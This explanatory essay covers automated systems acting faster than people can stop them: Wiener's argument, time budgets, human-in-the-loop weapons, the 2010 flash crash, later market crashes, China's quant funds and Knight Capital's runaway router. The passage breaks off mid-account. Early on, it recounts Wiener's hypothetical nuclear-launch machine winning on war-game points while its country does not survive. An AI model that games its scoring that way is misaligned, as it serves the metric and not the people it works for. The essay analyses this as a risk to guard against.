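# Automated decisions too fast for people to stop: algorithmic trading, missile launch and the case for limits

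## When is a decision too fast for a person to stop?

A decision is too fast for a person to stop when the harm arrives before that person can find out that something is wrong, work out what it is and make a stop take effect. Computer programs carry out much of the buying and selling on large stock exchanges. Air-defence systems on ships and around bases can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Satellites and radars monitor for nuclear attack, and their warning could leave a head of state a few minutes to decide whether to launch missiles in reply. People have formal authority to switch off the program, override the air-defence system or refuse to launch, but that authority is useful only if they have time to use it.

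It also matters whether anyone can undo or repay the harm. An exchange can sometimes cancel a mistaken trade, and a firm can repay money. A late intervention is worth least when the harm is irreversible, meaning that no later action can undo or repay it, as with a death or a nuclear explosion.

### Wiener's argument

The worry that machines can act too fast for people to stop them is older than electronic trading. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised it at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. *Science* published the lecture the next May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener disputed the view that people can always step in and change what a machine does because nothing comes out of it that somebody did not put in. He accepted that people can perhaps,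 sooner or later, understand every element of any machine they build, but argued that the machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it went about it, when it is too late for criticism to correct anything. He gave the example of a car that may already have hit a wall by the time the driver has seen the danger and reacted.

Besides having slow reflexes, a person may lack the information needed to know when to stop a machine, which is Wiener's more interesting point. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, a neurological condition in which patients may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because they get no sensation of where their limbs are. Wiener thought that this could be as disabling as paralysis. An operator with a working off switch is in the same position if the machine works through its data faster than the operator can follow: "we may not know,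 until too late, when to turn it off".

Even a slow process can be too fast for its owner to stop in time if the owner learns about it more slowly than it runs. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener's most serious example was a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It could not be trained on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity already, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive. Four years later, Wiener told U.S. News & World Report in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964) that people needed systems to "tell us when not to push the button".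 The 1960 paper was stricter about actions too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, requiring people to be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the IBM checkers program that Wiener used as an example, replied in *Science* that September. He argued that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and carries out only what its programmer specified or what follows from those specifications, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. This is a fair criticism of Wiener's claim that machines show originality, but it doesn't address his point about time. A program that follows its instructions exactly can follow a wrong one ten thousand times before anybody notices. Half a century later, reading about Wall Street's flash crash of May 2010 reminded the journalist Doug Hill of the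 car and the wall, as he recounted in Technology and Society's *Norbert Wiener and the Counter-Tradition to the Dream of Mastery* (2017). A flash crash is a very fast, deep fall in prices that largely reverses within minutes.

### The time budget

Wiener did no arithmetic on this, but the arithmetic is easy. Call the time between the start of a fault and the harm the time budget. An intervention works only if

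time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + time to take effect < time to harm

The 2026 analysis *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes nearly the same chain: detect, understand, decide, intervene. It adds that the stages can overlap, and that operators can shut a system down as a precaution when they see a warning sign, before anyone knows the cause. This saves the time that diagnosis would take, but some shutdowns will turn out to have been unnecessary.

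Four factors listed in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) help to show whether a person can stop a system in time: how long the system takes to have a significant effect, how well an operator can see its internal state, how much attention the operator gives it while nothing seems wrong, and how easily the operator can correct a failure. People tend to forget attention. If somebody checks a system once a day, a failure may go unnoticed for nearly 24 hours, however alert that person is during the check. Ease of correction matters once the failure has been noticed. If a service depends on the machine and has no backup, switching it off also does damage, so the operator has good reason to hesitate.

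Diagnosing a fault also takes time, and the fault continues in the meantime. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (2013), which uses the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems as an example, treats the value of an intervention as depending on the state of the system, the action and when somebody takes it. Another reading may improve the choice, but the chance of a serious failure may rise while people wait for it. In many such emergencies, the extra information is not available before somebody has to act.

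### How harm grows with delay

Many faults have no single "time to harm" because their damage builds up over time. The value of an intervention then depends on how the damage accumulates.

The simplest case is harm that accumulates at a steady rate:

loss = rate × delay

In a hypothetical example, a faulty trading program loses $10,000 a second, and a person needs 60 seconds to notice the fault, 120 to diagnose it and 30 to act. Assuming that the decision itself takes no time and the stop works instantly, the program runs for 210 seconds and loses $2.1 million. An automatic limit that trips after one second keeps the loss to $10,000. The limit trips without any diagnosis of the fault, and the same threshold will occasionally halt a program that is working properly.

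The time budget here depends on how much loss the firm can bear. If losing $1 million would ruin it, the budget is 100 seconds, which runs out before the employee has diagnosed the problem.

Other harm feeds on itself. Falling prices set off sales, and the sales push prices down further. If the loss doubles at regular intervals, then

loss = initial loss × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a second fault starts with a loss of $10,000 that doubles every 30 seconds. Against the steady fault it looks like this:

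| Delay before the stop | Steady loss, $10,000 a second | Compounding loss, doubling every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $10,000 | about $10,200 |
| 60 seconds | $600,000 | $40,000 |
| 210 seconds | $2.1 million | $1.28 million |
| 300 seconds | $3 million | $10.24 million |
| 420 seconds | $4.2 million | about $164 million |

For the first few minutes the compounding fault is the milder of the two. Someone who saw a loss of $40,000 after a minute might quite reasonably decide to watch it a little longer. It overtakes the steady fault just before the four-minute mark, and from then on a small delay is very expensive: every extra 30 seconds doubles the bill. Having more money in reserve doesn't help much either. A firm that could survive a loss of $10 million instead of $1 million would see its time budget for the steady fault rise from 100 seconds to 1,000. For the compounding fault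 it would rise from about 200 seconds to about 300. (No real loss goes on doubling for ever. It stops when the money or the buyers run out, which may not be much comfort.)

Some harm happens all at once. Suppose a false reading launches a missile that nobody can recall. The person who needs 210 seconds is too late, and so is the limit that trips after one second, because the missile has already left. The loss is the same whether the stop comes after a second or an hour. The missile might fly for half an hour, but this adds nothing to the time budget, since no action at the launching end during the flight can prevent the explosion. Any safeguard on that side has to act before the launch. It might be a person who must approve the launch, or a physical lock that blocks it by default. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that some safeguards prevent a hazardous action without anyone having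 to detect a specific danger first.

With many weapons, a person who steps in late can still prevent some of the harm. If a gun is firing at the wrong targets, every hit does irreversible harm, but someone who stops it after the third shot may save the fourth victim. If nobody stops it, it may keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre (2016) uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a malfunctioning system could do before a human operator corrects it. Damage potential grows with the hazard of the task and the time the operator takes to correct the system. For a weapon, it also depends on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can reach. Scharre adds that identical weapons share the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all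 of them, and the total harm grows with the number in use.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe how much control a person has over an automated system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts by itself and nobody can stop it in time.

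The terms describe human control over a machine, regardless of how intelligent the machine is. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) made this point to diplomats discussing autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A very intelligent machine can have a human in the loop, while a thermostat in an empty house, an example from Scharre's report, runs with the human out of the loop.

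The words "in time" make these terms depend on the time budget. Scharre considers a self-driving car with a steering wheel and a brake for the passenger. If the car is moving slowly and the passenger is paying attention, the controls are useful. At highway speed in dense traffic, with a passenger who is looking elsewhere, Scharre calls them "the illusion of control". The controls are the same in both cases, so having a stop button doesn't establish that a human is on the loop. A person who cannot notice a problem, diagnose it and act within the time budget is out of the loop, whatever the designers call the arrangement.

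A decision can be too fast for a person to stop even when the machine must wait for human approval, because the rest of the world may not wait. A person who has two seconds to approve a shot at an incoming missile can do little except agree with the machine. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls on the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, because with less than a few seconds the operator may become a rubber stamp. Five seconds is enough time to read a screen but hardly enough to check whether the information on it is correct. The proposal would also let commanders waive the minimum and would exempt time-critical defensive systems, so its protection would be weakest where people have the least time to decide.

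People use these labels loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to what the US Defense Department calls semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" to those it calls operator-supervised. It then describes the Altius drone, which the American arms company Anduril marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, however, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision to attack or abort, which puts the human in the loop. The same drone can fit either label, depending on the rules its owners follow when they fly it.

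### Markets and their vocabulary

Algorithmic trading is buying and selling by programs that decide the timing, price or size of orders. Most exchanges match orders using an order book, a running list of the prices at which people and programs offer to buy and sell. Suppose the order book for a share lists offers to sell 100 shares at $20.00, 100 at $20.01 and 100 at $20.05. A buyer who wants 300 shares immediately has to take all three offers, and the next buyer faces a higher price.

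A market maker is a firm that keeps offers on the book to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. It earns the difference, but risks the price moving against it while it holds the shares. Market makers supply much of a market's liquidity, which is the ease of trading a large amount without moving the price much. In a liquid market the book has many offers close to the current price, while in an illiquid one a modest order can use up the offers at several price levels.

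Many market makers are now high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often, at very high speed, and hold positions only briefly. Such a program can cancel its offers in a small fraction of a second when trading begins to look dangerous. This is prudent for the firm, but it means that the liquidity available to everyone else when a large sale began may be gone before the sale is finished. Each further order then moves the price more than the last, which is one way a steady loss can start to compound.

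### Warning of a nuclear attack

An early-warning system is a network of sensors and command posts used to detect incoming missiles. Satellites pick up the heat of rocket engines soon after launch, and ground radars track the missiles later in flight. Officers compare the satellite and radar data before they alert political leaders. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast can take much less. Detecting the missile, checking the warning and sending orders all use up part of that time.

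Launch on warning means launching nuclear missiles on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warhead has landed. A country might do this because its missiles in fixed silos are targets, and it may lose them if it waits for the first explosion. A leader makes the decision, but the flight time of the other side's missiles limits how long the leader has. The warning may be false, as several have been, and the leader may have to decide before anyone can find out. Launching on a false warning would do its harm all at once. Waiting is also harmful if the warning is true, though less so for a country that also keeps missiles on submarines at sea, where an attacker cannot easily find them.

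## What happened in the flash crash of 2010, and has it happened again?

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost several per cent of its value in a few minutes and regained most of it in the next twenty or so. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, reached its low at about 2:47 p.m., nearly 1,000 points (about 9%) below the previous day's close. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous since the morning, but no announcement that afternoon explains such a rapid fall, let alone the recovery.

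Most of the detail comes from two studies. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses exchange records that identify the accounts on both sides of every trade.

### A sale tied to trading volume

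The crash began in Chicago, in the market for a futures contract called the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The holder of one contract gains $50 for each point the index rises and loses $50 for each point it falls. An investor who owns many shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis, so that a gain on the contracts offsets the loss on the shares. The index was a little above 1,100, so each contract covered about $55,000 worth of shares.

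At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. According to the regulators, the same firm had made a comparable sale earlier that year, partly by hand and partly with programs that factored in price and time. That time, selling 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

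Traders normally tie sales to volume to limit their effect on the price, because a busy market can absorb more than a quiet one. But volume counts every trade, including purchases by people who don't want to keep what they bought. If one trader sells a contract to a second, who sells it to a third, volume rises by two but the number of people willing to hold the contract doesn't change. Suppose volume doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute because traders are passing the same contracts around. The program's sales then double from 4,500 to 9,000 a minute, although no new buyers have entered the market.

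Something like this happened on 6 May. Over the three previous days, about 5,900 E-minis had traded each minute. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 a minute under the 9% rule, and the whole order would have taken well over two hours instead of the 20 minutes or so it actually took.

The program's own sales were part of the volume it was measuring, so in principle it could drive itself. A simple model shows how strongly. Let *B* be the volume per minute that has nothing to do with the program, *S* the program's sales in one minute, and *m* the number of times each contract it sells changes hands, counting the first sale. Then

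sales in the next minute = 0.09 × (*B* + *m* × *S*)

If *B* is 50,000, sales settle at about 4,900 a minute when each contract changes hands once, about 8,200 when it changes hands five times, and 45,000 when it changes hands ten times. If each contract changes hands more than eleven times, sales keep growing until the order is complete.

The real program stayed far from that extreme. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen and a half minutes before the low, or about 2,600 a minute. It may have fallen behind its target of nine per cent of trading volume. Themis Trading, a brokerage that blamed the high-frequency traders for the program's pace, calculated from the regulators' figures that about 424,000 contracts traded between 2:41 and 2:44. Nine per cent of that is about 38,000, which is more than the program had sold by 2:45. So the volume rule sped up the selling a great deal, but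 the program and the other traders drove each other's trading less than the rule alone suggests.

### How the buyers ran out

High-frequency traders were among the first to buy from the program, but they kept little of what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues classified over 15,000 accounts by how they had traded on the three days before the crash. Some of these accounts bought and sold all day while holding few contracts. They called the 16 most active of these High Frequency Traders and the other 190 or so Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders' combined position never went above about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers' never went above 1,500. Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, while the program's order was to sell 75,000.

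In the minutes before the crash, other investors intent on selling also sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors intent on buying bought. Most of this excess went to traders who bought the futures and simultaneously sold the corresponding shares, profiting from the difference in price. This kept the futures market going a little longer by moving the selling into the stock market.

Between 2:41 and 2:45 the E-mini lost more than 5%. In the last seconds, the high-frequency traders were mostly trading with one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official figures showing that from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The regulators called this trading back and forth a "hot potato" effect.

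By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained on the book, less than 1% of the morning's level. Selling at its average pace, the program would have used up those orders in 24 seconds, even if nobody else had been selling.

People had about thirteen minutes to intervene, measured from the start of the program, which was enough time for somebody at the fund group to press a button. Measured from the steep part of the fall, they had about four minutes, and in the last fifteen seconds nobody could have done anything useful. But a trader at the fund group who watched the screen throughout might well have seen no reason to stop the program. Prices were falling on a day of bad news, and the firm was selling futures because it feared that they would fall. Wiener described a similar situation in 1960, in which the operator has a working switch but perceives nothing that would prompt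 him to use it.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds under a safeguard called Stop Logic. It guarded against cascades of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. When few buyers remain, one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic paused the market if it found that a cascade would move the E-mini more than six index points, about half a per cent.

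During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could take place. The exchange then matched the waiting orders at a single price, in an auction like the one that opens each trading day. Ordinary trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices steadied and soon began to rise, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

Five seconds is too short for a person to find out why a market is falling, but it is a long time for a trading program. The pause interrupted the chain of sales, and the auction let buy orders collect instead of trading against sell orders one price level at a time. This plausibly explains the recovery, and the timing fits very well. But this was only one pause, and futures that had just become 5% cheaper would probably have attracted some buyers anyway.

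When trading resumed, the selling program still had about 40,000 contracts left to sell. It finished at about 2:51, while prices were rising, so it sold more in the six minutes after the pause than in the thirteen before it. Once enough buyers had come back, the market could absorb faster selling from the same program.

### The stock market after the futures had turned

Shares were hit harder than futures, and for some the worst came after the E-mini had begun to recover. The regulators learned from interviews that many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation. Some then decided to trade less or to stay out. Each firm acted as a precaution, but together they left hundreds of securities without buyers at once. Unlike the exchange's pause in the E-mini, which had stopped both buyers and sellers, the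 firms' pauses removed buyers while small investors' stop-loss orders to sell kept arriving.

Bad information made this worse, the finance scholar James Angel said in testimony published by the U.S. Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Firms that usually buy when prices dip cannot do so if they don't trust the prices on their screens. With the serious offers gone, orders were filled at "stub quotes", extreme prices that market makers entered only because the rules required them to quote something. Some shares sold for a penny, and shares of the auction house Sotheby's sold for $100,000 each.

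Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices 60% or more away from the security's last price at or before 2:40. The exchanges agreed that evening to cancel these trades. Soon afterwards, the SEC reported an initial count of 286 affected securities.

This undid the most absurd trades but left many bad ones in place. For example, if a stop-loss order had sold someone's $40 share for $15, a drop of 62.5%, the exchanges cancelled the sale and the seller got the share back. If the order had sold it for $17, a drop of 57.5%, the sale stood, even though the share was worth nearly $40 again half an hour later. Someone had to choose the cutoff after the crash, and so decide whose losses to undo.

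### The argument over causes

The regulators' account begins with the large sale of 75,000 E-mini futures contracts in a market that was already short of buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read the report as showing "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) listed the European news, high volume and falling liquidity before the sale. CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, objected to the emphasis on the sale, replying that the order made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that more than half of it went through while prices were rising.

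The 1.3% figure is a weak defence, because a day's volume includes all the contracts that traders passed back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues compare the order with a more useful quantity, the 6,000 contracts that the intermediaries were willing to hold. The regulators also found that no other trader had changed position by as much in one day so far that year. CME's second point is stronger, because if the program could sell 40,000 contracts into a rising market, its size alone cannot explain the fall.

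Nanex, a company that sells market data, raised a more technical objection. It argued that the fund group's program never sent orders that would trade immediately, and only placed offers and waited for buyers to accept them. Such a seller adds to the supply but does not use up the remaining bids. Menkveld and Yueshen, two finance researchers who studied the program's trades, found instead that half of its orders were limit orders, which set a lowest acceptable price, and half were market orders, which sell at whatever price is available. They doubted the official account for a different reason. The link between the E-mini and the main fund that tracks the S&P 500 may have broken down during the crash, so that traders who would normally buy whichever was cheaper and sell the other no longer kept the two prices in line. On that view, the futures fell so far partly because demand in other markets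 could not reach them.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders from the beginning. In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. Slides for an early version of the Kirilenko study, *The Flash Crash*, quoted the survey but concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash.

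The evidence for this comes from Kirilenko and colleagues, who measured, second by second, how traders' holdings moved with the price on 3, 4 and 5 May. They then tested whether that relationship changed while prices were collapsing on the 6th. It hardly changed for the high-frequency traders, but it did change for the slower Market Makers, some of whom did not trade at all that day.

An unchanged trading pattern can still do damage when conditions change. On ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of the volume from orders that sell immediately. Their share rose to 55% in the last 100 contracts traded before the best buying price dropped a step, and fell to 15% just after the drop. They were quick to sell to the last bidders at a price, and then sold much less. When there are plenty of bids just below, this costs other traders a fraction of a cent on the dollar. It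 can do much more damage when only 1,050 contracts are left in the whole book. Shortly before the pause, the same traders also sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier, and prices fell considerably further during that selling. The study shows that these traders did not start behaving differently, but it leaves open whether the market would have fallen as far without them.

In 2015 the US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in west London. He used a program for spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. On 6 May his program kept large sell orders a little above the market price, moving them with the price so that no buyer would accept them. The CFTC calculated that they made up 20 to 29% of all sell orders in the order book. Anyone who thought they were real would have greatly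 overestimated how many people wanted to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

Sarao broke the law, but his part in the crash is less clear. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used it on many other days without a crash. The fund group had also sold 75,000 contracts before without a crash, though more slowly, and the high-frequency traders had behaved the same way all week. The crash seems to have required a combination of a very large order, a volume rule and a shortage of buyers willing to hold the contracts. Sarao's orders perhaps contributed to that shortage.

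### Treasuries, sterling and crypto

Something similar to the crash of 6 May 2010 happened on 15 October 2014 to US government bonds, which trade in one of the most liquid markets in the world, but this time the price shot up. A bond's yield, the annual return to somebody who buys it at the current price, falls when the price rises. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 16 basis points (0.16 percentage points) and then rose back. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, which Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues presented for the agencies involved, shows that the fall took the first six minutes.

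The joint report by the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other US agencies, *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), found no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out at 8:30, an hour too early to explain the spike. The yield moved within a range of 37 basis points that day. It had moved further within a day only three times since 1998, each time after a major policy announcement. During the twelve minutes, no group of investors bought or sold nearly as much, on balance, as the fund group's order in 2010.

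However, offers had thinned out in the preceding hour. Banks asked for wider margins, and for a time some trading platforms had few or no offers from them. The high-speed firms kept their margins narrow but offered smaller amounts. They also placed most of the orders that used up other people's offers. As a group, these firms therefore both supplied liquidity and took it away, probably with different programs.

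Treasuries traded continuously through the twelve minutes and prices still recovered, which complicates the claim that the five-second pause ended the 2010 crash.

Sterling crashed on 7 October 2016, shortly after midnight in London, when few people trade the currency. It fell by about 9% against the dollar and recovered most of that within minutes. *The Sterling "Flash Event" of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, found several contributing factors but, again, no single cause. The thin market at that hour and automatic sales by firms protecting themselves against losses on options were both important. An automatic pause seems to have made things worse. When the Chicago exchange halted sterling futures, some firms that relied on futures prices as a guide stopped offering prices in the main currency market, which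 had no pause of its own.

Cryptocurrencies had a similar crash on 10 October 2025. Many crypto traders borrow most of the money they bet. If the price moves against them and their deposit no longer covers the possible loss, the trading platform automatically and immediately closes the position, usually by selling. That pushes the price down further and wipes out the next trader's deposit. After President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods that Friday, platforms closed more than $19 billion of such positions within a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Most of the sales that followed the threat required no human decision. Bitcoin fell by more than a tenth and quickly regained only part of the loss, so the episode fits the definition of a flash crash rather loosely.

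### Price spikes shorter than a human reaction

These events lasted minutes. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, Johnson and colleagues (2013) searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for much shorter ones. They counted cases where a price moved at least ten steps in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8% within a second and a half. They found 18,520, or roughly fourteen per trading day across the whole market. For comparison, they noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that she is in trouble.

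Johnson and colleagues based their argument less on the number than on a change in the pattern. Below roughly that duration, the events became much more frequent and their sizes followed a different statistical distribution. They concluded that the market has a separate, all-machine regime at such speeds. They suggest that programs that must act within milliseconds have time for only a few simple strategies, so many of them use the same one and trade in the same direction at once.

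Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, had already offered a more ordinary explanation for such events. They studied the most volatile months of the period and attributed most of the spikes to aggressive use of "intermarket sweep orders" in a market split between many exchanges. US rules generally stop an exchange from carrying out a trade at a worse price than another exchange is showing. Sweep orders are exempt, provided that the sender also sends orders to the better prices elsewhere. Since the rules protect only the best price on each exchange, a large sweep order can then trade at worse and worse prices on a single exchange.

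If this is right, one person with one oversized order could cause a half-second spike, without a crowd of competing programs. The duration of an event matters because it shows that nobody could have intervened while it lasted, but it doesn't show what caused the event. The sweep-order explanation accounts less well for the change in the pattern at around 650 milliseconds, which Johnson and colleagues' model tries to explain. But even if a model reproduces the pattern, something else may have produced it.

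*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined sudden large moves in shares on the Nasdaq exchange. On average, high-frequency traders bought while others were selling in a hurry and sold while others were buying, which steadies the price. The study found little sign that these traders caused the moves. But when several shares moved sharply at the same time, they took more liquidity than they supplied. So they are most helpful when a single share moves sharply, and least helpful when many fall together, as on 6 May 2010.

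### China's quantitative funds in 2026

The same argument returned in China in July 2026, as share prices fell for weeks. *量化“罪与罚”* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reported that Shanghai's main index fell by over 7% between 1 and 20 July. The STAR 50 index of technology companies lost almost 17% in one week. Many small investors blamed quantitative funds, which choose their investments with statistical models and usually trade through programs.

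This was not a flash crash, and by one standard the funds weren't trading at high frequency. Chinese rules forbid anyone to sell a share on the day they buy it, so a fund can't trade the same share back and forth all afternoon, as traders did with the E-mini. Critics complained more about the funds' similarity than their speed, because funds with similar models may all sell together. 虎嗅网's *跌停潮之后* (2026) gives the critics' main figures, which are that quantitative funds hold only 2 to 3% of the value of tradable shares but account for 30 to 40% of daily turnover.

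The funds' trade association denied it. Wu (2026), in *Quant funds blamed for China’s market decline. Data suggests they softened fall*, reported the association's finding that several large funds had been net buyers on some of the worst days. According to 杜 (2026), in *科技股大跌是因为“量化砸盘”？*, the association's committee got this information from leading brokers and the funds themselves. These sources have an obvious interest in the answer, though it may still be true.

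Even if the funds were net buyers for the day, they may still have deepened the fall. A fund that sells heavily in a morning panic and buys back slightly more in the afternoon is a net buyer for the day. High-frequency traders were also net buyers in the worst fifteen seconds of the 2010 crash, by about 200 contracts, while trading 27,000. To tell whether the funds deepened the fall, we would need minute-by-minute records of their trades, like those Kirilenko and colleagues had for Chicago.

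The evidence that the funds did not start it is stronger. Technology shares were falling in several countries. South Korea's main index had dropped almost 10% on 23 June, enough to halt trading for 20 minutes. On 2 July Meta announced that it would rent out spare computing power, which investors took as a sign that the boom in AI equipment was peaking. 虎嗅网 points out that in China itself, large institutions that do not trade by formula appear to have sold at least as actively as the quantitative funds.

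The same article describes how the funds could still have made the fall steeper. In normal conditions, many of their models buy shares that have become unusually cheap, which steadies prices. But each fund also has a separate risk system that overrides the model and orders sales once losses reach a set limit. When prices fall far enough, a fund that would have bought has to sell instead. If the funds have similar limits, many will sell at about the same time. Each fund is sensibly protecting its own investors, but together their sales push prices down further. The article treats this as a coherent but unproven explanation, which seems right.

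On this account, the programs didn't create the downward trend, but they compressed several weeks of decline into a few days. Another commentary, 虎嗅网's *到底是不是量化惹的祸？* (2026), compares the funds to a murder weapon: a knife is not the root cause of a killing, but if it turns into a machine gun, the weapon does seem to bear a little of the responsibility. The difference between causing a fall and amplifying it matters a lot for deciding whom to punish, but it matters less for stopping the fall, because both reduce the time available to act.

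The authorities began acting against the funds' technical advantages before the fall. In early June the head of China's securities regulator promised to prevent abuse of these advantages, as Xinhua's *China's securities regulator pledges to refine program trading, boost top-tier institutions* (2026) reported. At the end of August two industry associations issued rules on how clients connect to brokers' trading systems. One of the rules bars clients from keeping their own computers in a broker's machine room any longer, where orders have the shortest distance to travel, according to 王 (2026), in *券商交易系统接入新规今起实施，划定多项禁止性红线*. In October technology shares fell sharply again, and Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout* (2026) reported losses across the industry that wiped out the year's gains. Slower connections may make trading fairer to small investors,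 but they do little to stop funds with similar loss limits from all selling on the same morning, because the funds don't need to be especially fast to do so.

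## Why could Knight Capital's staff not stop its trading program?

On 1 August 2012, a Knight Capital program sent orders that nobody wanted. Knight owned the program and the computers it ran on, so the problem was simpler than a flash crash, which usually involves many firms that cannot switch off each other's programs. Knight's staff had about 45 minutes to disconnect the system, and by the end the firm had run up positions that cost it more than $460 million.

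Knight was a broker in Jersey City that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details of that morning come from the SEC's 2013 order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### The eighth server

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, for example, the router might send out ten orders for 100 shares each. It then had to count what it had bought and stop at 1,000.

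An old router function called Power Peg originally kept such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. The change broke Power Peg, but this had no effect as long as nothing switched it on.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, which would start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. On servers with the new code, "yes" marked an order as part of the scheme, but on servers with the old code it still switched on Power Peg. Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody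 noticed the omission, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which had no working counter of shares traded, so it kept sending small orders long after a customer's order had been filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders were complete, but the router never received that information. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares.

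The error was in the number of trades, nearly 19,000 for each of the 212 customer orders. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of each order would not have helped. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it would have revealed the error almost at once, but Knight did not do this. Knight did limit how far an order's price could stray from the market, but the limit did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were.

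### Forty-five minutes of diagnosis

The first warnings came at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened, when an internal system sent the first of 97 emails to a group of Knight's staff. The emails named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Customer orders meant for trading before the opening had triggered them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in. Even someone who did might not have been alarmed to read that a function retired nine years earlier was disabled. Nobody used the emails to find the fault after the opening either.

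Staff quickly noticed that something was wrong. When the market opened, senior employees saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. But they could not tell how serious this was or where the positions came from.

Knight's main monitoring screen, PMON, showed positions only after the trades had been made. It gave no automatic alerts and did not display limits, so whoever was watching had to know already that this account's limit was $2 million. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate that morning. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not tell from a large total which program was responsible.

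Knight relied mainly on its technology staff, who looked for the cause while the router went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This was reasonable, because the trouble had begun on the first morning the new code was in use, and going back to the previous version is a standard remedy. But the previous version contained Power Peg, and incoming orders still carried the flag that switched it on, so the seven servers that had been working correctly began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. If the flagged orders were spread evenly across the servers, the fault now affected eight times as many orders.

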